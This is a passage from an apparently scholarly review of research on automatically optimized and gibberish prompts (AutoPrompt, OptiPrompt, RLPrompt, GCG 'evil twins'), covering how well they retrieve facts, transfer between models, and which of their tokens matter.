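OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on the random network, compared with 50.8% on the real BERT. Almost all of its correct answers there came from giving the most common answer for the relation. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, probably only because a token search finds little it can use there. It can still exploit common answers, since on the real BERT it had found the "midfielder" prompt and others like it. When Zhong and colleagues randomized only BERT's embeddings, AutoPrompt did find some answers. For instance, it got 57.5% of the continents right,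 all by answering "Antarctica", the correct continent for 72% of the places in the test.

Their most informative control split the LAMA facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if they could predict it from the training facts with the simple program that used names, or by training a BERT that started with either random weights or random embeddings. The remaining facts were hard.

| Prompts for BERT | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) | All facts |
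|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 27 points on easy facts and by 2 on hard ones. Summed over all 41 relations, about four-fifths of the extra facts it got right were easy. About two-fifths of its net gain on hard facts came from the citizenship relation, where the hand-written template was ungrammatical. The 12-point gain is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems for Shin and colleagues' conclusion that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated", though that conclusion may still be true.

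The split between easy and hard facts only roughly separates guessing from knowledge. BERT may well have stored many of the easy facts, and a better program might predict some of the hard ones. OptiPrompt's result on hard facts also suggests that a search can retrieve some facts that hand-written prompts miss. For example, the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, which OptiPrompt got right, while the hand-written prompt gave London and AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen. But AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

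BERT clearly stores facts, or at least good guesses about them. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues gave BERT a sentence that stated the fact before it filled in the blank. They then changed the answer in that sentence, so that an actor born in Yokohama was now born in Yorkshire. With hand-written prompts, BERT's accuracy at giving the answer in the sentence fell from 69% to 28%. Those prompts involved no search, so the drop must reflect information or associations that BERT already had. With AutoPrompt's prompts, accuracy fell from 91% to 56%.

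### What a search-based probe needs

An optimized prompt that draws out an answer is good evidence about a model only if the same search fails on a similar control model that lacks the relevant knowledge. The search must also be strong enough for its failure on the control to be informative, as AutoPrompt's score of zero illustrates. Zhong and colleagues tested more flexible methods, soft prompts and full training, on the same control, which gives a better idea of how much the search data can explain.

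Counting how often a prompt produces its most common answer also helps, because a prompt can have a good average score even if it produces the same answer for every subject. The hand-written prompts used for comparison should be carefully written, or the measured gain from search will include the gain from fixing bad grammar.

These controls matter even more when the search has a single target. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned a certain sentence but doesn't normally output it could use GCG to look for a prompt that produces it. Success would be weak evidence that the model had learned the sentence unless the same amount of searching failed on a model that never had.

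### Moving fact prompts between models

If an optimized prompt relies on a regularity of language, it should also work on other models. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues tested this in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), using AutoPrompt and 15 models from 2018 to 2020. The models included several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, as well as BART and T5, which process the whole input before they generate an output. The tests used only LAMA facts whose answers were a single token in every model's vocabulary.

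They also tried searching with two models, using the first model's gradients to propose replacement tokens and the second model to choose the best of them. The strongest pair used BERT-base to propose tokens and T5-large to choose among them.

| Model tested | Hand-written prompts | Found on the same model | Found on BERT base | Found on BERT base and T5 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 41.1% |
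| BERT large | 35.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa large | 31.6% | 44.1% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| BART large | 27.1% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| T5 large | 28.2% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Average of all 15 models | 22.0% | 32.6% | 26.9% | 29.5% |

Discrete prompts found on BERT base lost little accuracy on BERT large and more on other model families. They still beat the hand-written prompts on average, so some of their benefit transfers. Soft prompts hardly transferred. For example, those found on BERT base scored 2.3% on RoBERTa base.

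The overall averages overstate the gain from searching with two models, because they include the models used in the search. On the 13 models used in neither search, the average rose from 24.7% to 27.4%. The gain also depended heavily on which models were paired. With T5 large as the proposer and a medium-sized GPT-2 as the judge, the prompts transferred worse than those found on T5 alone.

These scores are also close to what is possible without knowing anything about the subjects. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 26.9% on this test, although those answers are chosen by looking at the test data. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, Rakotonirina and colleagues did not separate easy facts from hard ones. Some of what transfers could therefore be rules such as "answer midfielder", which would work on any model that completes "defensive" in the same way.

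Their comparison of the prompts gives some support to the idea that readable wording transfers best. Real English words made up 86.0% of the words in the best pair's prompts and 81.7% in those from BERT alone. For "location", BERT alone gave "X contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in Y" and the pair gave "X specialisedingly based headquarters in Y". Models with different tokenizers may split an invented word like "slalomgraphers" differently, which could explain why such words transfer badly. But prompts from BERT and GPT-2 medium contained even more real words, 88.6%, and transferred no better than those from BERT alone.

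The evidence on word order is weaker. Prompts from the best pair and prompts from BERT both scored 11.5% after their words were randomly shuffled. Rakotonirina and colleagues report that the pair's prompts depend less on order because they kept 27.9% of their original accuracy, compared with 23.0% for BERT's, but that share was larger only because the pair's prompts started from a lower score. Results also varied widely from one shuffle to the next. Word order clearly mattered for both sets, even though the prompts look like loose collections of words.

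Another result is evidence against non-human features. The prompts that worked best on the model used in the search were also closest in meaning to the hand-written ones, as measured by separate word vectors. The correlation was above 0.9, though it rests on only a few sets of prompts.

### Gibberish that classifies reviews

Prompts seemed to transfer better in classification. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the gradient-guided search with reinforcement learning. A small network writes prompts, a program scores them on the target model, and training shifts the network toward prompts that score well. The method needs only the model's outputs. With 16 labelled examples per class, five-token prompts let RoBERTa large classify 92.5% of film reviews correctly, versus 82.8% for a hand-written prompt and 75.0% for AutoPrompt.

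Deng and colleagues then moved two-token prompts between models. Prompts found on GPT-2 medium scored 90.5% on RoBERTa large, almost the same as the 90.7% for RoBERTa large's own prompts. Among the worst results, prompts from a compressed version of RoBERTa scored 59.8% on GPT-2 large, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Prompts generally worked better when moved from small models to large ones than from large to small. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that prompts from larger models lost more accuracy when moved, but they had no clear explanation for this.

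A follow-up by Deng and colleagues suggests that the transfer relies on ordinary English. Their search kept finding words such as "Absolutely", "Totally" and "downright", so they built prompts from these words by hand. Adding only "Absolutely" between a review and a blank for "great" or "terrible" gave 91.7% on RoBERTa large and 87.8% on GPT-2 large. A person would fill in the blank the same way. Deng and colleagues instead took the transfer as a sign that language models share structures that "may not follow human language patterns".

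Other prompts are harder to explain. With the string "imentariesariesaryary" as its prompt, RoBERTa large sorted news stories into four topics with about 80% accuracy, slightly better than with the hand-written prompt "News:". Deng and colleagues give this result for only one model, so the string could work only because of a quirk of RoBERTa.

### Fragile prompts and plain instructions

Small changes can make these prompts perform worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) used AutoPrompt to find natural language inference prompts for RoBERTa large. The prompts scored 68.3% on CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset. Shuffling their tokens lowered the score to 54.2%, and deleting a single token lowered it to between 59.4% and 65.6%, depending on the token.

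The prompts also did not transfer to another dataset for the same task. Prompts found on CommitmentBank scored 36.1% on MNLI, a larger dataset with three labels, where guessing would get about a third right. But prompts found on MNLI scored only 37.7% on it, so the search had found little that could have transferred. MNLI prompts scored 42.9% on CommitmentBank.

The prompts also relied on odd answer words, which AutoPrompt chose automatically. In one case, the model had to signal entailment with "1890", "1886" or "1889". Ishibashi and colleagues compared these prompts with a readable one that scored 95.1% and was barely affected by shuffling. But they had also trained the model's weights with the readable prompt, so the comparison is not a fair test of readable wording.

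Optimized prompts once had practical appeal because they needed few labelled examples and let a user apply one model to many tasks without storing a separately trained copy for each. Their advantage over hand-written prompts was already shrinking in the larger models of the time. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiments, hand-written prompts beat AutoPrompt on the two largest versions of GPT-2. In Deng and colleagues' tests on rewriting reviews to change their tone, the best hand-written instruction scored 62.3 on GPT-2 XL and the best optimized prompt scored 62.8, although optimized prompts did better on average.

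Once developers trained models to follow instructions, a user could just ask where Dante was born, so there was probably little reason to run hours of computation to find a fragile prompt. But plain instructions are not always the best way to measure what a model has stored. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that training models to follow instructions made them worse at recalling facts, and that even the best template missed facts that other wordings retrieved.

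More recent tests therefore vary the wording instead of looking for one ideal prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in any suitable context, such as the original source text cut off just before the answer. It counts the fact as known only if the model can still give it when the question is reworded or asked in the opposite direction. A prompt that makes a model call every player a midfielder could pass a test that accepts any context, but it would fail the test for knowledge.

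## Gibberish prompts that reproduce an ordinary prompt's effect

Most instructions, such as a request to explain how stars form, allow many acceptable replies, some more likely than others. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues searched for unreadable prompts that would produce the same replies as an ordinary prompt, with the same likelihoods. They call such a prompt an evil twin, "twin" because it works like the original and "evil" because people can't read it. Many of their twins imitated the original better than a fluent paraphrase did, and many also worked on other companies' models. Both results could be evidence that models rely on non-human features, but both also have simpler explanations.

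### Measuring the distance between two prompts

To compare two prompts, Melamed and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs they lead to:

KL(p\* ‖ p) = E[ln P(d | p\*) − ln P(d | p)]

Here p\* is the original prompt, p is the candidate, d is a reply that the model generates from p\*, and E is the average over such replies. The divergence is zero when both prompts give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the usual replies to p\* become less likely under p.

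Nobody can average over every possible reply, so Melamed and colleagues sample n of them from the original prompt:

KL ≈ (1/n) Σ ln P(dᵢ | p\*) − (1/n) Σ ln P(dᵢ | p)

The first sum does not contain p, so it is the same for every candidate. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the second sum. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the best candidate is the prompt that makes the whole sample of replies most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. The search needs the sampled replies but not the original prompt, and GCG can run it with its usual loss, summed over many target texts instead of one.

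Suppose a model asked to name a fruit gives only three different replies, and a sample of ten contains five apples, three pears and two plums.

| Prompt | Apple | Pear | Plum | Average loss on the sample | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.030 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.055 | 0.025 |
| Candidate B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.263 | 0.233 |

For candidate A, the average loss is −(5 ln 0.4 + 3 ln 0.4 + 2 ln 0.2) / 10 = 1.055. Subtracting the original's average loss of 1.030 gives the divergence. We subtract the same number for every candidate, so both columns rank them in the same order. Candidate B has the same most likely reply as the original but a larger divergence, because it makes pears and plums too rare.

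Divergences for real replies are much larger because they add up over every token. In a 100-token reply, a divergence of 16.3 would mean that each token is about 15% less probable on average, and a divergence of 4.4 would mean about 4% less.

The evidence that the twins reproduce the original prompt's effect is that they come closer to it than certain other prompts do. Melamed and colleagues also write that the twins "provably elicit similar behavior", citing Pinsker's inequality. By this inequality, the probabilities that two prompts give to any set of replies differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2, and most of the twins are above that.

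### Starting from a readable guess

For the main experiment, Melamed and colleagues drew 100 instructions at random from Alpaca, a dataset for training chat models, and had Vicuna-7B generate 100 replies to each. They then tried several ways to infer a prompt from the replies. In one, they showed the replies to GPT-4, asked it for five short prompts that could have produced them, and picked one at random. They also ran GCG starting from arbitrary tokens (a "cold start") and from a GPT-4 guess (a "warm start"). Two variants of the warm start were meant to give more readable prompts.

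Each cell below shows how often the prompt in the row had a lower divergence than the prompt in the column. A tie counts as half a win for each.

| Method | Against GPT-4's guess | Against cold start | Against warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's guess | – | 46% | 8.5% |
| Cold start | 54% | – | 10% |
| Warm start | 92% | 90% | – |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | 81% | 69% | 30% |
| Warm start with restricted vocabulary | 94% | 92% | 56% |

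A cold start from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4's guess, while a warm start from that guess nearly always improved on it. The large gap between them shows how easily GCG gets stuck, since the cold-start search could also have reached prompts as good as the warm-start ones. Melamed and colleagues got similar improvements from warm starts with coding instructions on three other small models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2B.

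The search did not find a gibberish equivalent for every instruction. For the instruction to rewrite "He found the lost key beneath the sofa" in the passive voice, no method brought the divergence below 36.

### Stars and soil

One of the examples Melamed and colleagues highlight is the instruction "Describe the star formation process." The first three prompts below are from their main comparison, and the rest are from their full results.

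| Source of the prompt | Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
| Search from that guess | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Search from arbitrary tokens | stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | 5.3 |
| Another GPT-4 guess | Describe the process by which a star is formed. | 13.2 |
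| Another GPT-4 guess | What is the star formation process? | 0.7 |

The garbled prompt is much closer to the original than the fluent question that the search started from. But the last question, which is also fluent, is closer than any of the gibberish. GPT-4 wrote it, but the random draw assigned it to a different run. The same thing happened with several other instructions. For one about the cause of the ice age, a fluent guess scored 2.2, better than the 10.4 that the search reached from a different guess. The 92% win rate therefore compares a long search with one randomly chosen GPT-4 suggestion. Using the best of the five suggestions would have been a fairer test of fluent text.

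The two other GPT-4 guesses about stars mean the same thing to a person, yet their divergences are 13.2 and 0.7. The divergence depends on the exact wording of the replies. Replies to the original prompt probably often repeat the phrase "star formation", which is less likely to appear when the prompt doesn't contain it. A paraphrase can therefore get an equally good answer and still have a high divergence. A low divergence shows that the replies are worded and arranged alike, not that the gibberish is clearer to the model than the paraphrase.

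Sometimes the gibberish also contains more of the request than GPT-4's guess does. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." includes "két", Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", leaves out the number. The guess scores 19.4, and the twin scores 3.7.

The cold-start prompts are a better test because the search had no initial guess from which to take words. It still often found words on the topic. For "Calculate 7 times 5.", it found a string containing "Seven", "times" and "fünf" (German for "five"). For "When were atomic weapons first used?", it found "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and part of a Russian word for "use". A person who knew some of these languages could guess both requests. These examples are evidence against the idea that the search mainly finds patterns with no meaning to people, though some cold-start prompts are much harder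 to read.

### Trying to make the twins readable

The fluency penalty adds a second term to the loss:

average loss on the replies − γ ln P(p)

P(p) is the probability the model gives to the prompt itself, and γ sets how much this counts. Melamed and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, which would reward gibberish. This is probably a mistake, since their prompts became more fluent. With γ at 0.05, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but did worse than the ordinary warm start on 70% of the instructions.

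The other variant removed about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens that did not occur in a sample of English text. This got rid of the special characters but made no statistically significant difference to the divergence. Neither variant brought the prompts closer to the original, but the second result suggests that the search works about as well with scraps of English alone, without foreign scripts or odd symbols.

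Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that gibberish results from an incomplete objective. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question given its answer is proportional to

P(answer | question) × P(question)

An ordinary prompt search maximizes only the first factor, but their method uses both. It starts with a guess from a second model, which they trained to generate questions from answers. The method then proposes small edits and accepts or rejects each one at random, with odds that depend on both factors.

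On 371 factual questions, using a version of Llama-3.2-1B, the method produced questions that made the answers slightly less likely than the real questions did but were more fluent than those from any other method tested. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", while the real question was about Wimbledon titles. With the second factor added to its loss, GCG still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, but its prompts became much more fluent when it started from the backward model's guess.

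Much of the gibberish therefore seems to come from the search's scoring objective and starting point. But matching 100 full replies is much harder than producing a short factual answer, so fluent prompts that reproduce an ordinary instruction's effect may be rarer.

### Ratings on fourteen models

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues took the 100 warm-start prompts they had found on Vicuna-7B and entered them unchanged into 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original instruction, with scores of 1 (not at all), 2 (to some extent) or 3 (faithfully).

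| Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 5 | 24 | 71 |
| Mistral Small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 7 | 28 | 64 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Mistral Medium | 16 | 30 | 54 |
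| Mistral Tiny | 24 | 22 | 53 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 28 | 19 | 53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Claude 3 Haiku did worst, and every other model got the top rating for more than half of the prompts. The most useful comparison is with Vicuna-7B, which got only 71 top ratings for prompts found on it. Gemini Pro and OpenHermes-2.5 got at least as many, which an accident of Vicuna's weights is unlikely to explain. (Four rows add up to 99, as they do in the paper.)

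A news item, George Washington University's *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins*, suggests that different models may share some higher-level representation of prompts. Shared keywords are a simpler explanation. All 100 searches began with a readable guess, and many of the results still contain its main words. For example, the twin of an instruction about a car-sharing platform includes "data model for a driver on a car". Melamed and colleagues did not test the cold-start prompts or short keyword lists, such as "aerate soil two ways", on these models. Without those comparisons, we can't tell from the ratings how much the gibberish adds. It may add something, since replacing single tokens showed that Vicuna's output also depends on many of the odd-looking ones.

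The ratings also measure less than the divergence does, because a reply could earn a 3 by answering the instruction even if the model would rarely have given that reply to the original prompt. The judge was the same language model that wrote the starting guesses and produced one of the sets of replies. Melamed and colleagues report no human ratings to check its ratings against. They also give no ratings for replies to the original instructions, so it is unclear how close to 100 a model could have come.

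### Moving prompts between model sizes

A second transfer experiment used neither readable guesses nor a judge. Melamed and colleagues ran it on seven models from Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. They took 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a dataset about everyday situations, and searched for a twin of each sentence on each model from a cold start. They then measured the divergence of every twin on all seven models.

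The table gives the averages for four of the model sizes, which range from 70 million (70M) to 6.9 billion (6.9B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Found on | Tested on 70M | Tested on 410M | Tested on 1.4B | Tested on 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.3 | 22.9 | 26.6 | 28.5 |
| 410M | 16.7 | 16.2 | 21.6 | 22.5 |
| 1.4B | 17.1 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| 6.9B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 19.7 |

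Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer very well from large models to small ones, but less well from small to large. They compare a prompt's divergence on the new model with its divergence on the original one. The average divergence rises from 13.3 to 28.5 when prompts are transferred from the smallest model to the largest, and falls slightly, from 19.7 to 18.0, in the other direction.

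But the search also left higher divergences on the larger models to begin with, which makes transfer to smaller models look easy. Comparing each transferred prompt with those found on the new model removes much of the difference. The smallest model's prompts are 44% worse on the largest model than the largest model's own prompts, and the largest model's prompts are 35% worse on the smallest. Between the 410M and 6.9B models, the order reverses, with prompts 14% worse when they move to the larger model and 29% worse when they move to the smaller one. Prompts from the 70M model do transfer badly, but the averages don't support a general rule that prompts transfer better from large models to small ones.

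Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts optimized for classifying text generally transferred better from smaller models to larger ones than the reverse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that pattern in only a few cases among models current in late 2026. A prompt optimized for the model Jev 1.13 to solve chess puzzles improved the performance of all seven other models. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite brought the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse.

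## What the tokens in an optimized prompt do

The gibberish twin of "Describe the star formation process." contains "of stars", so a model might respond to those two words and ignore the rest. Researchers can test this by deleting, replacing or moving tokens and checking whether the output changes. The most detailed tests are in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which found that much of a typical optimized prompt is either readable or dispensable, and that the same changes to ordinary text have similar effects.

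They took Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens and had a model continue each one by always choosing the most likely next token. The continuations were about eight tokens long. They dropped passages where the model came close to reproducing the real article, because it might have memorized those. For each remaining passage, they used GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that led to exactly the same continuation, and discarded the searches that failed. This left 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, the model they studied most closely. They repeated the main tests on two other Pythia models and three from OLMo, another open model family. Because these prompts only had to match one continuation, they imitate the original passages less closely than the twins that Melamed and colleagues found by matching 100 sampled replies.

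### Four kinds of token

The first test removed tokens from each prompt one at a time, keeping each removal that left the continuation unchanged, until any further removal would change it. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about a fifth of all the tokens were prunable. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the prunable tokens but only 24.1% of the rest. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that prunable tokens are there because the search has to produce ten tokens even when fewer would be enough.

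The program could almost never remove the last token, which usually leads naturally into the output. The researchers checked this by counting how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Most pairs within the optimized prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

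In the second test, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile and recorded which substitutes left the continuation unchanged. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute. The average was 303, but the median was 15, because a few tokens had a great many. They call tokens with many substitutes "fillers" and tokens with few "keywords". In their examples the cutoff is 50, though the counts form a continuous range.

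Substitutes for a keyword tend to be related to it in meaning. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Sometimes the relation is loose, as when "then" replaced "before". Fillers can be replaced by unrelated tokens, most often word fragments, numbers and common names such as Moore or Smith, but unlike prunable tokens, they can't simply be deleted.

One of their prompts for Pythia-6.9B is

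pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry "

where the question mark stands for a character that does not print. The model continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The original passage ended with "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark.

| Kind of token | In this prompt | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | the quotation mark | Almost any change alters the output |
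| Prunable | "proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and the unprintable character | The model gives the same output without it |
| Keyword | probably "critics" | Only a few tokens, usually related ones, can replace it |
| Filler | probably "Ryan" | Many unrelated tokens can replace it, but deleting it alters the output |

The last two rows are guesses based on the general results. Still, a person who saw "critics" followed by an opening quotation mark might well expect a line from a review.

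Other replacements changed the output in ways a person could predict. The prompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" produced "to sell it to pay off her debts." When the program replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, the output no longer mentioned debts and instead described taking a break from work and going for a walk. In another prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

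These examples are more striking than the averages. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In 59% of those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, as measured by word vectors. The original token was closer to the new word in 48% of them. Both figures would be around 50% if meaning played no part, so the tendency is real but modest.

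### Can people tell which tokens matter?

The four researchers also read each full prompt and its output, and labelled tokens as important or unimportant. The tokens they called important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 35 for those they called unimportant. (The paper's main text gives 15 for unimportant tokens, but that is the median for all tokens, so it is probably a mistake.) On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63.3% of the time and at least three agreed 89.8% of the time. If they had labelled tokens by flipping coins, the expected rates would be 12.5% and 62.5%.

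The labels therefore contain information about what the model responds to. But the labellers were experts who had designed the study, and they could see the output. Spotting that "critics" belongs with a film review is much easier than predicting a film review from the prompt alone. The result shows only that optimized prompts make some sense in hindsight, which is weaker than being readable.

### Word order

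Rakotonirina and colleagues expected the tokens before the last one to work as an unordered set of keywords. They shuffled the tokens and compared the new output with the old one using BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases and equals 1 for identical texts. For scale, "to sell it to a wealthy collector" scores 0.32 against "to sell it to pay off her debts".

With all the tokens shuffled, the average score was 0.03. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06, so the order of the other tokens matters too. This may be partly because shuffling separates the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split. Some neighbouring tokens may also form short phrases. Among neighbouring pairs that occurred in the Pile in either order, 60.5% were in the more common order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This tendency towards natural order is too weak to explain why shuffling removes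 nearly all of the score.

### Ordinary text has spare tokens too

The researchers then ran the same tests on the Wikipedia passages. On Pythia-6.9B, the program shortened more than 99.5% of them without changing the continuation, removing 61% of their tokens on average. Most of the passages had removable tokens among their last ten. As with the gibberish, the last token was the hardest to remove, and the remaining tokens included both keywords and fillers.

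The table compares the six models. The averages include prompts that the program couldn't shorten.

| Model | Optimized prompts it could shorten | Tokens removed from optimized prompts (of 10) | Tokens removed from ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 60% | 1.2 | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73% | 1.9 | 61% |
| Pythia-12B | 86% | 2.9 | 63% |
| OLMo-1B | 60% | 1.2 | 61% |
| OLMo-7B | 60% | 1.2 | 62% |
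| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 27% | 0.4 | 54% |

Only one model in the study was trained to follow instructions, and its optimized prompts had far fewer prunable tokens than those of the other models. The finding that a fifth of the tokens do nothing may therefore not apply to chatbots, the type of model people mostly use.

The comparison supports the view that models do not need well-formed sentences to produce fluent text. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) also fits this view, reporting that deleting tokens from randomly chosen worked examples until they no longer read as natural language can match earlier prompt-optimization methods on a range of tasks.

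But the percentages do not mean that the gibberish is less wasteful than prose, because a 39-token passage contains much that has no bearing on the next eight tokens, and the search had only ten slots. After pruning on Pythia-6.9B, an ordinary passage still had about 15 tokens and an optimized prompt about 8. The gibberish produces the same continuation with roughly half as many tokens, so each one probably matters more.

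### A test that seems to disagree

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues had tested and rejected the same idea, that a few related tokens drive the output and the others are junk. They replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt, one at a time, with the unknown-token symbol, which stands for text that a tokenizer can't represent, and measured the KL divergence between the replies before and after each change. Replacing a token generally had a larger effect in optimized prompts than in the original instructions. For Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few tokens in the optimized prompts could be replaced without any effect.

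The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 substitutes for each token and checked whether any worked. The median number that worked was 15, so for half of the tokens, at least 99.85% of the substitutes changed the output. The average was 303, or about 3%. A single fixed substitute would therefore change the output nearly every time, whether it replaced a keyword or most kinds of filler. The unknown-token symbol may also be particularly disruptive, because it seldom appears in training data.

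The measures differ as well. Greedy decoding gives the same text as long as the likeliest token stays in first place, while the divergence registers any change in the probabilities. Suppose a model has two options at each step, and damage to the prompt lowers the probability of the likelier one from 0.9 to 0.6. The output stays the same, but the divergence for that step is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.23

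It reaches 1.8 over eight such steps. So a token that is prunable by the first measure can have a clear effect by the second.

The studies also compare the gibberish with different kinds of ordinary text. Melamed and colleagues used instructions, many of them short, while Rakotonirina and colleagues used long passages with many unneeded tokens. Both results are consistent with most tokens in an optimized prompt contributing something, a few contributing a lot, and some contributing too little to change the most likely output.

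Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced one random token in prompts that had made a model output a chosen sentence, and more than 70% of the prompts stopped working. This result is consistent with most prompts containing at least one token that the model does not need. If about two tokens in ten can be pruned, a random deletion should still break most prompts.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues later reported results closer to the picture of a few dominant tokens. Across the models they tested, one token usually had a much larger effect than the others, in both natural and optimized prompts. They deleted each token in turn and used the resulting divergence as its influence score. One optimized prompt for Pythia-1.4B imitates an instruction to construct a web address for a book recommendation site. Its most influential token was the closing punctuation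 "?).", which scored 3.68, followed by "URL" with 2.65 and the next token with only 0.77. In the original instruction, the final full stop also scored highest, with 4.00, ahead of "Construct" with 2.04.

The evidence on word order is less consistent. In their earlier paper, Melamed and colleagues shuffled both prompts in each pair and measured which prompt's replies changed more. The table shows how often it was the natural prompt.

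| Model | Search from arbitrary tokens | Search from a readable guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (seven sizes) | 100% | – |
| Phi-2 | – | 97% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% | 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | – | 25% |

On Pythia, order mattered less for the gibberish in every pair, while on Mistral it usually mattered more. Melamed and colleagues found no significant difference for Vicuna, although the 95% interval for the readable start, 29% to 48%, lies just below 50%. They attribute the variation to the model family, but the starting point also had an effect, in opposite directions for Gemma and Vicuna. The BLEU scores from Rakotonirina and colleagues are too close to zero to resolve the question. These results don't seem to support a general claim about whether optimized prompts are more or less sensitive to order than ordinary ones.

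### Are rare tokens responsible?

Melamed and colleagues (2025) studied token rarity in two models whose training text they could search, Pythia-1.4B and a small model they had trained on simple children's stories. The small model's tokenizer used whole words, so the gibberish prompts optimized for it contained no word fragments or foreign scripts. One prompt that imitated a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas". Optimized prompts therefore don't depend on word fragments, though fragments may make them look stranger.

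Besides containing rarer tokens, the optimized prompts had more even token frequencies than natural language, in which a few very common words make up much of the text. Melamed and colleagues measured this evenness with normalized entropy, which is 1 when every token in a collection occurs equally often. On Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.93 for the optimized prompts and 0.80 for the natural ones.

Optimized prompts may contain many rare tokens because most entries in a vocabulary are rare, and GCG proposes tokens from the whole vocabulary without regard to how common they are. A string of random tokens would also be full of rare ones. Another proposed explanation is that the search exploits poorly trained tokens. To show that rarity helps, researchers would need to compare optimized prompts with random strings, or exclude rare tokens from the search.

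The replacement test also shows that most positions did not need a rare token, at least when the other tokens stayed in place. All the substitutes came from the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile, and at least one worked for about three-quarters of the tokens that survived pruning.

### Different units inside the model

Two prompts can produce the same output while the model processes them differently. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for such differences in two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They compared hand-written prompts, five-token prompts from AutoPrompt, and soft prompts, all used to retrieve facts from LAMA.

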